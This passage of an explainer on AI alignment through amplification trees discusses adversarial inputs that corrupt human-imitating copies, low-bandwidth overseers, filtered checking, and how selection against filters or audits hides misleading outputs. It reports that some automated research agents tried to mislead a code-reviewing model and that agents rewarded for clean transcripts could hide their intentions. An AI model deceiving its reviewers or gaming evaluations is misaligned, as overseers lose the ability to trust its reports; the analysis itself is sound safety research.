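"When did this happen?" passes easily because it comes up in answering many questions, such as what caused the Great Depression or what the Spanish flu led to. "Can we ignore the 1931 readings from the gorge because the gauge was new?" probably fails, since hardly any question except the ministry's would lead to it. A copy would have to ask something more general instead, such as how unreliable new river gauges usually are.

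Selection causes the most trouble for the fifth condition, which Christiano treats as an important open question. Nobody in the dam tree received a message that turned him against the ministry, so the ministry would have got the misleading report even if security amplification had worked perfectly.

### Judging a report that nobody reads whole

For the first condition, Christiano proposed *meta-execution*. The copies exchange messages made of text and pointers, which are labels for other messages or copies. A copy might see only "Does [1] follow from [2] and [3]?" He can look at what a pointer refers to, start a new copy, send a message to a copy, or finish by replying. Every look and every message uses one unit of a budget, perhaps a billion units for the whole job, and a copy who asks for help has to hand over part of his budget. Neither messages nor copies change, so anyone can consult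 a copy again as he was before he saw a particular question.

In the dam example, the top copy could ask, "Does report [1] support conclusion [2]?" without opening the report. One helper returns a pointer to a list of the report's claims. Others take one claim each and ask what it depends on. Far down the tree, one copy looks up the year of the first river reading, and another compares it with the year measurements began. The copies may find the missing records this way without any of them reading two pages of confident prose.

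Christiano tested the idea on imaginary weaknesses. In one example, a copy fails whenever he sees or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, a separate copy can represent each word and answer questions about it, while others work out that the sentence denies something about an activity, so no copy has to put the three words together. The copies can also vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer one of them into producing the phrase. The phrase may still turn up by accident in a long computation, and Christiano would use reliability amplification to handle such accidents.

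An argument that is far more convincing than it should be is a harder case, because somebody has to judge it. The copies could check it one step at a time, and Hugh could then read a summary of the steps and ask whether someone who reasoned that way ought to have been convinced. If a single step was at fault, the copies could break it down further. But Christiano saw that an argument might pass at every level. The argument would convince Hugh, and so would the account of how it convinced him, and the account of how that account convinced him. Further rounds of security amplification would never remove such an argument. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that the argument would deserve to be called unreasonable.

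The dam report comes close. "The section writer chose the estimate with the clearest explanation" sounds like good practice to Hugh, and a summary of that summary would sound just as good. A copy would find the fault only if it thought to ask about the data. If the tree compares millions of drafts, it will favour those with a satisfying answer to every question the copies usually ask.

Some judgements are intuitions that a copy can't break down. Christiano suggests testing these on many versions of a case with randomly changed details, and treating each reaction as one piece of evidence. This should work well against exploits that depend on exact wording. If an exploit requires twenty particular choices between two phrasings, a random rewording preserves it about once in a million. However, rewording doesn't restore missing river records. And if copies always reword drafts before comparing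 them, the exploits that win will be the ones that survive rewording.

People can test meta-execution by playing the part of the copies. Christiano tried this in a project on automating programming and became more optimistic. He later added a note saying that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

### Ten words at a time

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, realised that people who discussed amplification had two different kinds of overseer in mind. A *high-bandwidth overseer*, like the Hughs in the dam example, spends between 15 minutes and a day on a question and can read as much as he has time for. A *low-bandwidth overseer* can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, including both the questions and his helpers' replies. He can pass longer documents on to other copies but can't read them.

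Christiano felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible messages and unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders converted these numbers into more familiar units:

| Kind of message | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

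A limit this tight protects well against selection for rare attacks. At 30 seconds per message, 400 people working full time could test all 10⁸ messages on a copy in about a year. After that, the testers would have seen every message a copy could be sent. The limit protects much less against ordinary preferences. "[1] has a clear explanation" and "[2] has a wide error range" both fit into ten words, and Hugh would still prefer the first. Neither message would have worried the testers, because neither makes anyone stop cooperating.

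This protection limits what Hugh can do. If he can receive only 10⁸ different messages, developers could write down his reply to each one and replace him with that lookup table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a job, no matter how often the tree consults it, should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

The tree would lose any skill that Hugh has but can't explain. Wei Dai's example was a fluent translator, who reads a whole sentence and thinks of a good translation without being able to say how. Christiano accepted that a tree in which nobody sees the whole sentence would translate worse. After enough rounds, its members might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano hoped that such an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common queries, could still reason about anything if there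 were enough copies of the overseer. The tree could make up for some lost skills by learning to use outside help, such as human translators, but it would then have to decide how far to trust them.

Christiano's evidence that the copies could still recognise pictures came from three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and support that with a claim about the angle between two lines. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily. That may be true of pictures, where every dispute ends in a pixel that anyone can check, but a dispute about whether cheap electricity is worth moving three villages doesn't end in something anyone can check.

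Saunders became more nervous about the whole scheme after working out the difference between the two overseers. With high-bandwidth overseers, an AI can learn to reason from people who see the problem in front of them, but one corrupted copy may corrupt others. If the overseers are low-bandwidth, people have to work out how to reason explicitly, even about philosophical questions they haven't solved, before the AI can learn from them. Christiano seems to have had doubts as well. In a later discussion, one participant remembered him as still split 50–50 between the two kinds. Another, who supported amplification, thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred to have the tree filter out strange inputs.

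### Rulebooks, short messages and second readers

Udell's 2022 paper combines several of these safeguards. Hugh would follow a rulebook while the model learns from him. The rulebook would forbid open-ended searches over possible computations, since these can find texts that no human would write. It might also require him to say that he can't safely answer political questions, or questions in decision theory (the study of rational choice), where Udell expects the most credible threats. Messages between copies would be limited to perhaps six common words. A second set of copies would read the first set's transcripts and cut off any copy that seemed to be working against the tree, which would roughly double the computation needed.

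Wei Dai thought Udell was overselling these fixes. Narrow channels bring all the difficulties Saunders had described. If the tree refuses political questions, it can't help people make moral and social progress as quickly as they make technical progress. Decision theory may be impossible to avoid, because a rival could make the tree's owners a real threat or offer. A rival AI could also run the kind of search the rulebook forbids, and might find a message that looks innocent but leads a copy deep inside the tree to write an adversarial question himself.

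Udell replied that he had assumed a world in which no rival with AI assistance could send messages into the tree. He accepted the loss on politics, where he thinks people reason badly anyway, and hoped the tree would help build a better system that could handle such questions later. He was more worried about decision theory, and called his answer inadequate.

The rulebook has another gap even without a rival. Any sensible rulebook would let a copy ask for ten drafts, so copies that all obey it can still carry out a very large search together.

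Short messages have a similar weakness. Another reader of Udell's paper observed that if copies can send only 280 characters per message, the first message only has to make the copy above ask a question that lets the process continue; it doesn't have to convert anyone. The reader also doubted that a trained model would always follow the rulebook, since it might encounter stronger reasons to break it than Hugh encountered in training.

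The second readers wouldn't have stopped the dam report either, if their job was to look for copies who had turned against the ministry. To stop it, they would have had to compare the rejected work with the chosen work. A reader who saw all 750 estimates might notice that most of the chosen flood estimates used thirty years of data, while many of the rejected ones used more.

### A tree that checks its own work

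In 2019, Christiano proposed building such checks into every answer. He was concerned about patterns that spread from copy to copy. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ copies, selection among these patterns could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans.

In his *filtered HCH*, a copy answers a question as before, but a filter examines the transcript before the answer goes to the copy above. The filter first looks for the best argument that something is wrong with the transcript, then decides whether, given that argument, the tree should treat the transcript as a problem. Both steps use copies whose own work is filtered. The check runs three times, and if the majority verdict is bad, the copy above receives an error symbol instead of an answer.

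Suppose an ordinary computation turns malicious with probability ε, and the check takes k times as much work. Each check then fails with probability about kε, and at least two out of three fail with probability about 3(kε)². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, the chance that at least two fail is about three in ten billion. If k is 1,000, it is about three in a million, which is worse than having no filter. The calculation assumes that failures are independent of each other and of the question. A question that misleads every copy would break that assumption.

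For such questions, Christiano relies on a property he calls universality. *Towards formalizing universality* defines one version, meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The essay leaves open whether large enough teams of people can have this property, or whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally can't understand them.

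If the filter is universal in this sense, deliberate policing can keep up with whatever the tree produces. Suppose some pattern in the tree can trick the copies. The trick works for a reason, and the pattern in some sense contains knowledge of that reason. A universal filter has that knowledge too, so it can reject the trick. As the tree grows, its patterns can get better at tricking the copies, but the filter also has a larger tree to draw on. This supports Christiano's hope that safeguards would outgrow accidental hazards.

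The argument is strongest against something that has a plan. The dam example had no plan to discover, and a filter with all the copies' knowledge would have approved the answer. A critic of attempts to keep malicious optimisers out of AI training made the same point, that training can select for a malicious optimiser's behaviour without creating one.

Rohin Shah noticed another gap. A system's universality depends on whether we would trust its beliefs over those of simpler systems and over our own. The definition allows us to trust the system either because it is right or because it has found invalid but extremely convincing arguments. Shah thought, but wasn't sure, that Christiano meant to handle the second case by restricting what the copies can read and by filtering.

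Distillation also makes the filter's job harder. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that training can compress the results of a search into something like a lookup table, which has no beliefs about why its entries are there. An overseer therefore has to understand the whole training process as well as the finished model. In the dam example, the filter has to study how the winning drafts differed from the losing ones. If it could do this, it might detect that drafts using short data records keep winning, even though no copy knows this. Universality with respect to the whole selection process would cover that case, but nobody has shown that a tree can achieve it.

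### Filters and audits

A check is a filter if it decides which answers win, and an audit if it examines answers after the tree has chosen them, even if the same people do the same checking. Once candidates have to pass a filter, the search favors answers that pass it. An audit measures how often the tree misleads people, and the search can't adapt to it as long as nobody uses its results to choose answers.

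Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports are misleading. Fifty of them leave out data, and auditors catch 90% of these. The other fifty state every fact correctly but give a slanted impression, and auditors catch only 10%. Auditors therefore flag 50 reports in total. If a slower investigation shows that they catch half of all misleading reports, the operator can estimate how many there are by doubling the number flagged.

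Suppose the operator withholds the 50 flagged reports. That leaves 50 misleading reports, 45 of them slanted. A second team of equally good auditors, whose misses are independent of the first team's, would flag about nine. The number of misleading reports has fallen by half, but the number flagged has fallen by 82%. If the operator still doubles the count, he will believe 18 misleading reports are left. Training the next model on the reports that passed would worsen the distortion, because most of the misleading examples it learned from would be of the kind that auditors miss.

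Agents can also try to get around a filter. Some of Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, tried to mislead the model that reviewed their code. The human researchers checked the agents' transcripts as an audit. If developers rewarded agents for transcripts that looked clean, this check would become another filter, and the agents could learn to leave their intentions out of the transcripts.

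The most demanding use of a judge is to train a model against it. Ought moved from having a tree of people answer questions to having the tree evaluate answers, which suits reinforcement learning. In the same discussion that touched on low-bandwidth overseers, one participant was much more optimistic about a scheme in which the model only imitates the tree's answers and evaluation is only a safety check. When evaluation supplies the reward, training can exploit every flaw in it. The supporter of amplification mostly agreed. He considered requiring the model to pass an inspection of its inner workings, separately from its reward, but doubted that this would prevent much gaming. He also wanted training to push the model towards being easy to inspect, which that requirement alone wouldn't do.

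Developers can also select on an audit without meaning to. Suppose they build ten versions of the tree, each of which misleads in 10% of its reports. Auditors examine 100 reports from each version and catch half of the misleading ones, so they flag five per version on average. By luck, the version with the fewest flags will have only about two. The developers adopt it, double the count to account for the misleading reports the auditors missed, and announce that it misleads in 4% of its reports, although the true rate is 10%. If they audited it again on new reports, they would probably see about five flags and discover their mistake.

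An audit protects an operator only if he acts on it, so some feedback is unavoidable. The harm this feedback can do grows with the number of alternatives he compares. If he uses an audit to choose among ten designs, he can make a rare hidden flaw at most ten times as likely, but for a training run that consults the auditors millions of times, the corresponding limit is too high to be useful. He can also respond to a bad result by repairing the cause. In the dam example, he could require every flood estimate to list the records it leaves out, then order a new audit from people who took no part in the first. If he uses the second audit only to decide whether to keep using the tree, it gives the search almost no feedback to exploit.
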